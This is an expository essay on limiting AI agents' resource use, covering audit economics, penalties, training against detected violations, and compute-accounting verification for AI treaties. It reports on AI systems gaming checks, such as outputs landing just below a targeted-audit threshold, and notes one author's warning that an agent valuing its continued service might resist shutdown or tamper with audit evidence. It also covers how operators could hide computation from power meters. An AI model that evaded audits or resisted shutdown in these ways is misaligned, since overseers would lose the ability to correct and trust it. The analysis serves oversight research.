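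When the owner can commit to an audit rate, no penalty is the best one, because a larger penalty with fewer audits would always be cheaper. With a penalty of $990, the owner needs to audit only 1.25% of months, and with $9,990 only 0.125%. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, proves a version of this for contracts that pay an agent more when an inspection finds good work. In one example, an organisation buys AI-written code and has experts review a random 10% of the modules. The organisation can always improve the contract by inspecting less and promising more, so no contract is the best one. Contracts close to the limit offer enormous payments that the agent has almost no chance of receiving. No real budget could cover those payments, and the contracts would deter any agent that dislikes risk.

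Garbuz and colleagues find two ways to restore a best contract. One is to assume that the principal cannot commit, so that, as in the inspection game, it must be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting whenever it inspects at random. The other is to forbid paying more after an inspection than without one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) applies the same analysis to delegating work to AI and notes the surprising result that, even without commitment, random inspection can leave the principal better off than a fixed inspection rule.

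Scarce audits can also fail to deter overproduction when many agents overproduce at once. Suppose 100 agents each run a workshop and send reports, and the owner can run ten audits a month, all on reports that look suspicious. If 20 reports look suspicious, each has a 50% chance of an audit, far above the 12.5% needed to deter overproduction. If all 100 agents overproduce and send suspicious reports, the chance drops to 10%, and overproducing pays for each agent only because the others are doing it too.

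In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) plan for such cases by assuming that the agents settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the principal. They give efficient methods for computing the best audit policy, including under a limited audit budget, and separately treat the case where the principal can adjust its audits to the overall pattern of reports. Their motivating examples are welfare and credit fraud, where thousands of separate people would have to act alike to produce the worst equilibrium. The pessimistic assumption may suit AI agents better, because 100 copies of one model are likely to respond to the same situation in the same way.

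### What an AI agent can lose

So far the agent has had $90 to lose. If an audit only confiscates the surplus parts, *L* is zero and a violation earns *(1 − ad)g*. With an audit every month, the agent still keeps $2 on average, because audits miss one violation in five. Two independent audits a month would catch 96% of violations and leave it $0.40 on average. The gain falls to zero only if an audit is certain to happen and always detects the violation. Random auditing does not change this, since Garbuz and colleagues prove that it cannot induce any behaviour that a fixed inspection rule could not.

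But the penalty doesn't have to be large. If monthly audits detect 80% of violations, any penalty above $2.50 makes violations unprofitable. It is harder to find anything that an AI agent can lose.

Sanctions cannot affect the short-lived agents that Ye and Tan describe, but Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, points out that many agents now last longer. Personal assistants keep a memory, a mailbox, an account and a set of permissions for months, and their owners can take these away. Su argues that an agent whose decisions depend on its record and its future permissions may behave as if the future mattered to it, and that an operator can strengthen or weaken this tendency by how it runs the agent. Su does not claim that the agent minds such losses.

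A simple calculation shows how the size of the penalty depends on continuity. Suppose staying in service is worth $10 a month to the agent, and it values each month at a fraction *δ* of the month before. Dismissal then costs it

*L = 10δ / (1 − δ)*.

The loss is $90 at *δ* = 0.9 and $190 at *δ* = 0.95. It is zero for an agent with no future, because its *δ* is 0.

Su derives a minimum value of *δ* for an agent that might do careless work. If careful work earns the agent *u<sub>H</sub>* per period and careless work earns it *u<sub>L</sub>*, which is more, the threat of losing all future bonuses keeps it careful when

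*δ ≥ (u<sub>L</sub> − u<sub>H</sub>) / u<sub>L</sub>*.

With $6 for careful work and $10 for careless work, *δ* must be at least 0.4. This threshold is too low, because the formula assumes that careless work always ends the arrangement and careful work never does. In Su's model, the principal sees only whether tasks succeed, and careful work sometimes fails. If either assumption is wrong, the threshold rises.

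Su also tested whether mentioning such stakes changes what language models do. Each of 60 tasks, including finding a common slot in several calendars and planning jobs that depend on one another, ran under four conditions, for 240 runs in all. Half the runs included a message that the agent's "bonus and continued employment" depended on success. The smaller of the two models had a success rate of 90.0% without the message and 86.7% with it, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.62). When Su gave the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowed one retry, the success rate was 100% with or without the message.

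The experiment is good evidence against relying on threats in a prompt, but weak evidence about real penalties, because Su paid no bonuses and dismissed no agents. The tasks were also too easy to reveal much. The smaller model solved almost everything except the 15 scheduling tasks, of which it solved nine without the message and eight with it. And there was hardly any misconduct to deter, since the agents' claims of success matched the checked results almost perfectly.

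Su's simulation is also inconclusive. It ran 3,000 tasks with each of 20 random seeds, and removing the agent's stake in its future changed the return on resources by only 0.1%. Su argues that the bonuses were already large enough to secure effort, so the threat of dismissal added nothing. Su programmed the simulated agent to respond to incentives, so the simulation doesn't show whether a real agent would.

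Making an agent want to avoid dismissal also creates a danger that the inspection game leaves out. Su warns that an agent that values staying in service may learn to protect its position. An agent under a resource limit could then resist shutdown or tamper with audit evidence. Su's safeguards are to give new agents little authority, use several independent checks, and keep it easy for the principal to reset the agent.

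A penalty can instead fall on the company that supplies or runs the agent. For example, the company could forfeit a deposit after a violation. Companies respond to money, so weighing the expected penalty against the gain from a violation applies more directly to them than to the agent. The deposit deters violations only to the extent that the company can control what its agent does.

### Penalties applied during training

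Training can serve as a penalty even if each copy of the agent lasts for only one task. When an audit finds a violation, the developer can train the model so that later copies are less likely to repeat it. Agarwal and colleagues use the word "incentive" only for a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely.

In their main experiment, they trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote a program or declined. The auditor read the program and either accepted it or wrote one test that it expected the program to fail. A separate set of tests then determined whether the program was correct.

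Agarwal and colleagues scored each outcome from the overseer's point of view: 1.0 for a correct program that the auditor passed, 0.5 for a wrong program that it caught, 0.1 when the solver declined, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1.0 for an undetected wrong program. The rewards used in training could differ from these scores. In each of 80 rounds, a controller tried one of eight sets of rewards, and it increasingly chose those that led to higher scores. The comparison runs kept their rewards fixed or trained the solver alone.

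| Training | Wrong programs, as a share of all attempts and refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed reward for being right | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

Adding an auditor and fixed penalties made almost no difference. The improvement came when the controller kept changing the rewards. Agarwal and colleagues had expected this on theoretical grounds, because two learning systems generally don't settle into the equilibrium of the inspection game by themselves. They therefore designed the controller to hold the pair near a better state, in which the solver behaves well and the auditor seldom has to act.

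On 400 new problems from LiveCodeBench, a public coding test, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84.00% for the version trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. This was partly because it declined much more often. It also solved fewer problems, and its total score was lower than even the untrained model's. A workshop agent trained in the same way might avoid overproduction by making too few parts.

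Each method had one training run, so luck may account for some of the difference. Auditing is also unusually easy in programming, because running the tests settles whether a program works. An owner who wants to train an agent to respect a steel limit would first need an equally reliable way to find out how much steel it used.

According to the inspection game, an agent should respond equally to a 12.5% chance of losing $90 and a 1.25% chance of losing $990, but a language model in training apparently does not. In an experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), frequent audits with small fines gave better results than rare audits with large fines, even though the expected fine was the same. One likely reason is that a penalty affects training only when it is imposed. At an audit rate of 1%, most violations go unpunished, and the model learns from their success.

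The same experiment compared random audits with audits aimed at suspicious outputs, those on which two automatic scores disagreed. For the same number of audits, both improved the model by about the same amount. But under targeted audits, more outputs than expected fell just below the level of disagreement that would have triggered an audit, an excess of 3.7% (95% interval 0.1% to 7.5%). Under random audits, which have no such level, the excess was 0.1%. Targeting also led to more audits than planned, because the two scores came to disagree more often, and the share of outputs audited grew from the intended 5% to 8.2%. An owner who investigates every steel reading above 2,020 kg should similarly expect some readings just below that, such as 2,015 kg.

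*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) reports that a few random spot checks kept language-model agents about as safe as full audits, and that a strict punishment cut the share of failed audits to 17%. However, bad approvals stayed at or below 1.2% for every audit budget, so cautious rules for approving actions, rather than deterrence, may have prevented most of them.

### Judging a series of noisy signals

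An audit often produces inconclusive evidence, and an owner may have to combine the results of many audits before acting. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, shows that choosing a monitor for this purpose is harder than it looks. Liu considers an agent that may be honest or may deviate in one of two ways, and monitors that each report signal 1 or signal 2.

| Agent's behaviour | Monitor P reports signal 1 | Monitor Q reports signal 1 |
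|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 50% |
| Deviation A | 20% | 40% |
| Deviation B | 80% | 73% |

Monitor P separates every pair of behaviours more sharply than Q does, yet Q can be the better guide to whether the owner should act. Suppose the three behaviours are equally likely, so the chance of a deviation is two-thirds. The two deviations push P's signal in opposite directions, so a reading from P shows which deviation is more likely but leaves the chance that there was one at two-thirds. A reading from Q moves that chance to 69% or 63%. Steel readings have the same weakness as P if making surplus parts raises consumption and making parts too thin lowers it. Liu proves that however many readings the owner collects, some decision is still better made with Q.

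Liu then gives a rule for repeated audits with monitor Q. The owner collects signals from *n* tasks and restricts the agent's access if a particular signal appears even once. Liu's text names signal 2, but the formulas fit signal 1. For deviation B, Liu calculates that the rule deters any gain up to

*δ<sup>n</sup>[1 − (4/15)<sup>n</sup>]L*.

The term in brackets is the chance that signal 1 appears at least once in *n* tasks, and *δ<sup>n</sup>* is the discount for the delay before the penalty. A longer series therefore makes the penalty more likely but postpones it. With five tasks, *δ* = 0.99 and *L* = $90, the rule appears to deter violations that would gain the agent up to $85.

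That figure does not account for an honest agent, which produces signal 1 half the time and so faces a 97% chance of restriction over five tasks. Deviation B raises the chance only to 99.9%. That increase is worth about $2.60, so the penalty cannot deter an agent that would gain more than this by deviating. The rule even rewards deviation A, which makes signal 1 less common than it is under honesty and so lowers the agent's risk of restriction. An owner would do better to count the signals over a longer period and act when the number is clearly higher or lower than an honest agent would produce, although the penalty would then come later.

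### Limits when only the agent knows what it needs

In the inspection game, the limit is already set correctly, and the owner wants to know whether the agent kept to it. In practice, the owner often doesn't know how high the limit should be, and if the owner granted every request to raise it, the limit would no longer restrict the agent.

Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a principal who faces this choice but cannot fine or pay the agent. The agent knows the right level of spending but always prefers somewhat more. A costly audit reveals the right level perfectly. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an *escape clause*. The agent may spend any amount up to the cap without explanation or request an audit, after which the principal allows exactly what the task needs.

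Suppose the workshop needs between 1,500 and 2,500 kg of steel a month, depending on orders, and the agent always prefers to have 200 kg more than the workshop needs. The owner sets a cap of 2,000 kg with an escape clause, and the agent loses nothing by being audited.

- If the need is 1,700 kg, the agent takes 1,900 kg without an audit.
- If the need is 1,900 kg, the agent would like 2,100 kg but takes 2,000 kg. An audit would leave it with only 1,900 kg.
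- If the need is 2,300 kg, the agent requests an audit and receives 2,300 kg, which it prefers to the cap.

The agent asks for an audit only when its need exceeds the cap. The owner accepts some waste in the other months to save the cost of auditing them. Halac and Yared prove that auditing every case is never optimal, however cheap audits are.

When audits are more expensive, it can be better to audit only middling requests and let the largest ones through. This stops working if an agent with a middling need can avoid an audit by claiming a very large need. The owner therefore has to make the unaudited allowance so large that such an agent would not want it, and commit firmly to tolerating the waste when an agent takes it. Halac and Yared show that if the owner will always revise the allowance once it has learned something, the cap with an escape clause is the best rule whenever audits are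 worth using.

This arrangement suits AI agents in one respect, because the principal never has to impose a fine. The principal controls the agent by setting the size of its budget, which is possible even if the agent will exist for only an hour. A program outside the agent can enforce the cap, leaving audits for the exceptions. The arrangement is less suitable where nobody can verify the agent's need for resources. The owner could ask another agent to repeat a planning task and measure what it uses, but that might take as many resources as the original job and would not show that either agent was efficient.

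### The ratchet effect

An owner can also use an agent's past consumption to estimate how much it needs. If the agent used 1,700 kg last month, a limit of 2,000 kg looks generous, and the owner may reduce it. An agent that expects this has a reason to use the full 2,000 kg. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and Weitzman (1980) analysed it for factory managers whose targets depend on their earlier output.

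In Weitzman's model, a manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit produced above the target. The next target then rises by a fraction *λ* of the excess. One extra unit today therefore earns *b* now but makes later bonuses harder to earn. If the manager discounts the future at an interest rate *r* per period, the loss from higher targets is worth *bλ/(r + λ)* today. The manager keeps

*b · r / (r + λ)*.

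If each extra unit earns a $1 bonus, the interest rate is 10% a year, and the target rises each year by half of any excess over it, an extra unit is worth only about 17 cents. The same calculation applies to an agent that earns $1 for each kilo of steel it saves and then has its next allowance cut by half the amount saved. If saving a kilo takes more than 17 cents' worth of effort, the agent will go on using the steel.

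As a result, the owner's records are misleading, because they show how much the agent was allowed to use instead of how much it needed. An accurate scale would not correct this. The owner could promise to keep the allowance fixed for several years, so that the agent keeps more of the benefit of saving, but would then have to accept a limit that is too loose for a while. The owner could instead base the allowance on consumption at other workshops, but this comparison fails if they run copies of the same agent and all of them use too much.

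An agent that exists for one task has no later allowance to protect. In Weitzman's formula, its position is like that of an agent facing a very high interest rate, which keeps almost the whole bonus. Its short life makes it hard to punish but also removes its reason to hide savings, unless training has rewarded it across many tasks in which the limits were based on earlier use. If the owner gives the agent a long career so that dismissal will be a real penalty, the agent gains a reason to conceal how little steel it needs.

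## The view that the resource itself must be counted independently

An agent can hide how little steel it needs, but it still has to get that steel from somewhere. Supporters of *independent counting* want the principal to calculate consumption from what came in and what is left, using measurements that the agent neither supplies nor relays. The principal can then check the agent's report against the result. The method comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. If every kilogram is either still on the site or in a recorded shipment, an inspector does not have to know what the plant's managers intend.

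### The material balance

For a closed area and a stated period, inspectors calculate

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*.

In a store where nobody should consume anything, the result should be close to zero. In the workshop the agent turns steel into parts, so the same sum gives the amount it used. Suppose the month opens with 500 kg in stock, suppliers deliver 2,100 kg, no raw steel leaves, and the month closes with 560 kg:

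500 + 2,100 − 0 − 560 = 2,040 kg.

The agent's allowance is 2,000 kg, so it seems to have used 40 kg too much. Before accusing it, the owner has to ask how good the scales are. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 20 kg at each stocktake and 10 kg on the month's deliveries. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the balance is

√(20² + 20² + 10²) = 30 kg.

An owner who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm should investigate only when the balance is more than 49 kg (1.645 standard deviations) over the allowance, so the 40 kg raises no alarm. Even if the agent had used 40 kg too much, the alarm would go off only 38% of the time. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the true excess has to be about 99 kg, which is enough steel for 49 parts.

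Overuse is easier to detect over a longer period. Each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so over a year the errors in the eleven stocktakes in between cancel out. The standard deviation of the annual balance is about 45 kg, while an agent that takes an extra 40 kg every month has taken 480 kg. The owner would notice that easily, though not until most of the surplus had gone. But a constant error doesn't cancel, so a delivery scale that always reads 1% low would hide about 250 kg a year.

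The balance can also expose the agent that secretly makes 1,176 parts from its normal 2,000 kg, provided the owner weighs the parts and offcuts that leave the shop. The 1,000 reported parts, at 1.7 kg each, account for only 1,700 kg, so 300 kg is missing. If the agent shipped the surplus parts in the same crates as the reported ones, the weight leaving the shop would match the weight that came in, but anyone who opened the crates and counted would find 1,176 parts.

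Like a cap, the balance misses any route the owner hasn't found, such as a second supplier whose steel the agent uses up before the stocktake.

### Compute accounting

*Compute accounting* applies the same reasoning to AI chips. It is meant for checking developers and states, which might secretly break a regulation or treaty on large AI projects. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) adapted an IAEA framework to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They count chips because electricity has too many other uses, and because data and algorithms take up too little space for an inspector to find.

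In their scheme, the developer or state declares its large groups of chips, or *clusters*, and what it ran on them. The verifier must confirm that there are no other large clusters, that the declared jobs explain nearly all the work the known clusters did, that the jobs ran as declared, and that they obeyed the rules. Someone who wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these four checks is weakest.

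*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this would work for a limit on large training runs. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests the register, and then the data centre shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

The leftover is harder to calculate than it sounds. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips running for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can do at most *p* = 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, but real jobs achieve only a fraction *u* of that. A declared job of *D* operations therefore accounts for

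*D / (p · u)* chip-hours.

If the company declares a job of 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the verifier assumes *u* = 50%, the job accounts for 6 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours and leaves 1.2 million unexplained. The company may have used those chip-hours for undeclared work, or its engineers may have managed only 42%, in which case the declared job used all 7.2 million. If the verifier assumes 42% to avoid wrongly suspecting honest companies, a company that achieves 50% can hide 1.2 million chip-hours of undeclared use.

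Baker and colleagues report that about 50% efficiency is common in training, but that chips can run at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the hardware. They suggest that the verifier assume the best efficiency achievable in practice and help honest operators reach it.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The calculation also depends on *D* being true, since a false declaration could explain any number of chip-hours. The proposed check is to rerun random segments of the declared work on other chips and see whether the results roughly match. The check can't require an exact match, because the same computation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

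Sampling makes this practical. If 1% of the segments are false and a re-run always exposes a false one, 300 random re-runs have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many segments there are. If only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 re-runs for the same chance. But a re-run does not always expose a false segment, since a developer may be able to fake a result that passes without having done the computation. Baker and colleagues list tests against such fakes among the unsolved problems.

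The two sides also need somewhere to do the re-runs, because the company does not want to hand over its model and the verifier does not want to use the company's machines. Baker and colleagues propose a small *trusted cluster*, where the verifier supplies and guards the chips while the company controls what leaves the building, so that little more than a pass or fail gets out. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

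### How much a power meter can rule out

Unused chip-hours cannot be stored, so a verifier cannot check compute use by measuring what is left at the end of the month. If the company says that its chips were idle for part of the month, the verifier needs other evidence. Electricity use is an obvious candidate, because every operation uses energy and a meter on the power feed does not rely on the company's software.

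Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much such a meter can establish. They define

*β* is the largest hidden computation consistent with the power record, divided by the most computation the machine could do in that period in the declared number format.

At *β* = 0 the meter would rule out hidden work altogether, while at *β* = 1 a whole machine's worth of hidden work could go unnoticed. The value of *β* can exceed 1 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind the operator declared.

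The difficulty is that operations do not all cost the same energy. On the Nvidia A100, the AI chip that Kimpson and colleagues tested, the cost per operation varied by a factor of about 25. Judging computation by electricity is therefore like judging the workshop's output from its electricity bill without knowing how much each part takes. Let *C<sub>d</sub>* be the declared operations and *C<sub>h</sub>* the hidden ones, with average energy costs *r<sub>d</sub>* and *r<sub>h</sub>*, and let *E*<sub>0</sub> be the overhead, such as idle power and cooling. The meter measures only the total

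*E = r<sub>d</sub>C<sub>d</sub> + r<sub>h</sub>C<sub>h</sub> + E*<sub>0</sub>.

The verifier knows *r<sub>d</sub>* and *E*<sub>0</sub> only within a range and must accept any total that an honest operator could have produced. The width of those ranges, divided by the lowest possible *r<sub>h</sub>*, determines how much hidden work could go undetected in the energy reading. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

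In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of capacity. Each declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden operation used as little as 0.51 picojoules. The uncertainty about the energy of declared operations contributes 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or about 0.90, to *β*. Uncertainty about the overhead adds 0.26, which gives *β* = 1.16.

| What the verifier has or assumes | *β* |
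|---|---|
| A trusted meter, and confirmation that the declared work ran in its declared number format | At most 1.16 |
| The same, in a demonstration on real chips | At least 0.41 |
| Also observes the clock speed and where the data sat in memory, and re-runs the declared work | At most 0.34 |
| Also assumes that hidden work resembles one of two language-model workloads | At most 0.071 |
| Also assumes the overhead of a chip in active use | At most 0.059 |

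The 0.41 comes from pairs of runs that drew the same total energy, one honest and one with extra work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity. The problem therefore exists even without pessimistic assumptions. With only a meter and a confirmed number format, the true figure for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

The 0.059 figure is much less certain. It holds only if every condition in the table is met, and no method of observing the clock speed is ready for use. Kimpson and colleagues find that without one, re-running the work leaves *β* at about 1. Based on a comparison of chips of the same model, they also assumed that the verifier's hardware would use almost the same energy as the operator's. Hidden work may also not resemble the two workloads they measured.

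Even 1.16 may be too low for a real adversary. The computing centre did not let Kimpson and colleagues control the clock speed, which an operator could change, and they read energy from the chip's own counter instead of an external meter. They tested one chip model and have no figure for a whole data centre. Power readings are more useful for confirming that a chip is off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats complete shutdown as the fallback when monitoring leaves too much doubt.

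### Counters built into the hardware

A counter on the chip would remove the need to infer computation from electricity use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor. This *guarantee processor* would sit between the chip and the outside world and have access to every instruction and all data going in or out. It would sign its records with a secret key, and any attempt to open the case would erase the key. Records from many chips could be combined into a statement that a model took fewer than *X* operations to train, without revealing the actual number.

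The workshop's press could have a similar device, a sealed counter that reports only whether the month's total exceeded 1,000. Petrie and colleagues would also let the guarantee processor block forbidden work, so it would enforce the limit as well as check it.

The guarantee holds only if nobody can break the case or the processor. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. The record of existing chips is not encouraging. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the hardware security features of Intel and its competitor AMD. They also note that researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies. They see an advantage in keeping the checking device separate from the AI chip, because engineers can then design it for security without trading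 that against speed.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that Nvidia's H100 chips already count operations. Those counters exist for debugging, and software close to the hardware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary. A purpose-built counter would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips.

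### Chips missing from the register

Meters don't help with chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research organisation Epoch AI that amount to a material balance for the world's AI chips. Manufacturers have produced 20.2 million, and Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

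Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of data centres covers sites with only 15% of the chips, even though Epoch deliberately looked for the largest sites. New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors and three companies make the specialised memory they need. A register that started at the factory could therefore record most future deliveries. Chips delivered before the register began would be harder to account for because nobody counted them at the time.

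Searching for the missing chips works only for large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. One automated classifier found every site above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go unnoticed if the owner is hiding the site. The 10,000-chip threshold rests on one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

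Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because it may be possible to spread one training run across many scattered sites. For known sites, they recommend that inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them.

There are precedents for intrusive inspections. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power. The convention is therefore better evidence that governments will agree to intrusive inspections than that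 they will go through with them.

### Privacy and cost

Independent counting lets an outsider look closely at the business. A workshop's steel balance reveals little beyond how busy it is, but an AI developer's records can include its models, code and users' data. A sensor or network tap could also be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine the design of every device, that the devices have no internet connection, and that inspectors read the logs on site with the owner's staff present, as the IAEA does. They limit their scheme to very large projects partly to avoid giving governments a reason to monitor ordinary computers.

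These precautions add to the cost because the verifier needs secure devices, inspectors and a trusted cluster. Checks that depend on secure AI chips might also require replacing the chips already in use. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors and network taps could be cheaper because engineers can fit some versions to existing machines.

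The owner of a workshop faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose a full stocktake costs $150 and surplus parts cost the owner $200 a month. A monthly stocktake is worth it if it prevents more than three-quarters of the surplus. The alarm described above catches 95% of 49-part overruns but only 38% of 20-part ones, so an owner whose overruns are small may do better to count twice a year.

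### What is ready in 2026

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The methods discussed here differ widely in readiness.

| Method | State in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Possible now | Permission to enter, and evidence of what the chips did |
| Cloud companies' billing records | In use | Privately owned chips, and customers who spread work over several companies |
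| Coarse power metering | Possible now | A way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, and known error rates |
| Re-running declared work | Proposal | A cluster that both sides trust, and reliable tests for faked results |
| Full compute accounting with sensors | Proposal | Secure sensors and narrower estimates of computation |
| Guarantee processors and other on-chip meters | Proposal | Working, tamper-resistant products |

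Ansari's "currently deployable" rating for power metering is consistent with the results of Kimpson and colleagues. A meter can show that a large cluster is running, which helps an inspector look for undeclared sites. Establishing how many operations the cluster performed is much harder than detecting it if the operator is trying to mislead the inspector.

### From data centres to a single agent

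These works are about companies and states with thousands of chips, and none of them tests the method on an individual AI agent. Parts of the method carry over well. For money, it is a bank reconciliation. The owner uses the bank's figures to calculate what the agent spent, adding deposits to the opening balance and subtracting the closing balance. For steel, the owner needs a scale and someone other than the agent to read it.

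An AI agent's computing can be easier to check than a state's. Under a treaty, the inspected state owns the building and the chips and may have rebuilt both, but an agent's principal often owns or rents the machine. Suppose the principal rents a server with eight chips for a day, or 192 chip-hours, and the agent's declared jobs account for 180. The principal can look for the other 12 in records kept outside the agent's reach, fix the clock speed, or turn off the chips the agent does not need, whereas an arms inspector could only ask for these steps.

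But many agents do not run on the owner's machine. If the workshop agent buys model calls from a provider, the owner cannot inspect the chips and has to rely on a record kept by someone else, the provider's token count. That count would miss any calls the agent made through an account with a second provider, just as an inspection of declared data centres would miss an undeclared one.

Re-running is also of limited use. The owner can repeat a model call if someone kept the exact input and settings, but not a past negotiation with a steel supplier. The interviews and whistleblower schemes that Baker and colleagues recommend have no good substitute here either. A large AI project has hundreds of employees who might report a violation, while an agent running a workshop at night may have no human colleagues.

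### Uses too small to show in a total

Counting works best when the harm depends on the quantity. If the owner limits steel because steel is expensive, a 10 kg error in the balance costs the price of 10 kg of steel. But the owner might instead forbid the agent to make a certain brake part, because a single bad one could cause an accident. If that part weighs 2 kg and the balance has a standard deviation of 30 kg, making five of them would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 9%.

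AI research has the same problem. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the new algorithms in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Eight chips are 0.08% of a data centre with 10,000, far less than the uncertainty in any of the estimates above. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

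Baker and colleagues accept this limit and leave small projects out of their scheme. They add that an advanced AI system may not have to run on a large scale to be dangerous. Scher, who wants to verify a ban on certain research, relies much less on counting, because a verifier cannot tell from the number of chips in use whether the research is permitted. His proposals include interviewing researchers, placing auditors inside companies and having AI systems read the code.

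## The view that the agent must be built to keep its limits

An owner who checks only the steel balance will not find five forbidden brake parts. Caps and audits have the same weakness. Someone has to decide beforehand which resources to count, which accounts to include and what a "part" is, and the agent can break the limit through anything that person overlooked. On the fourth view, the agent itself must therefore aim to stay within the limit, especially if it is capable enough to find ways around the limit that its principal would miss.

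An agent with that aim would handle cases the owner never considered. If it had 15 spare parts on a shelf and the owner's definition did not mention spares, it would count them or ask the owner whether to. The owner would still need some way to tell whether the agent has the aim, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* doubts that looking inside the model could settle that question.

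It is also unclear how to give an agent such an aim. The obvious method is to put the limit in the goal, so that the agent tries to make exactly 1,000 parts instead of as many as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this might not limit the agent's use of resources at all.

### An agent that never stops checking

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a very capable agent whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it still can't be certain it succeeded, because it may have miscounted or its memories may be false. Since stopping gains it nothing and another check makes success slightly more likely, the agent keeps checking and keeps building equipment to check with. The same argument applies to smaller targets, such as the ten paperclips in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter.

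Suppose the workshop agent's only goal is to have made exactly 1,000 parts. After its first count, there is a 1% chance that the number is wrong. Each further check halves that chance, because the agent corrects the errors it finds. The *n*th check therefore raises the chance of success by

0.01 / 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

The first check adds half a percentage point and the tenth about a thousandth of a point. The gain never reaches zero, so an agent that loses nothing by checking never stops. Suppose instead that the agent loses a millionth of the goal's value with each check. The thirteenth check adds 1.22 millionths, so it is worth making. The fourteenth would add only 0.61 millionths, so the agent stops after 13 checks, with about one chance in 820,000 that the count is still wrong.

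Even a tiny penalty for each check is enough to end the checking. If the penalty were a billionth of the goal's value, the agent would stop after 23 checks. But the penalty has to be part of the agent's goal. If the goal mentions only parts, the agent has no reason to avoid a recount that uses $1,000 of the owner's computing. The owner could add a penalty for using computing, but would then also need penalties for using steel, electricity and other people's machines. The agent would have no reason to limit its use of anything the owner forgot, and the risk of forgetting something was the reason for building the limit into the agent.

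Halving is also an optimistic assumption. If a faulty camera miscounts the parts, counting them again with the same camera will repeat the mistake. The agent needs a different kind of check each time, so a simple count could require a great deal of equipment.

One objection is that the argument assumes an agent that pursues a single goal without restraint. *Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who holds that being intelligent is different from wanting something. People usually stop checking because they have other things to do. An agent with several goals would also have better uses for its time, but only until it had met them all. If every goal were as limited as the first, more checking would then be the only way left to raise the chance that it had met them.

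### Deadlines and repeated targets

Checking is useful to the agent because it can still correct a mistake, which it can no longer do once a deadline has passed. If the goal is 1,000 parts by 6 p.m. on the 31st, nothing the agent discovers at 7 p.m. can change whether it succeeded. A goal that limits both quantity and time should therefore be safer than one that limits quantity alone.

The wording of the time limit matters. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or making itself more intelligent first would be irrational, because it would delay the milk. But once the agent has delivered the milk, that reasoning no longer applies, and it may still doubt whether it brought the right thing. A late correction is better than none, so it again has a reason to check without end. An instruction to deliver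 the milk within ten minutes avoids this.

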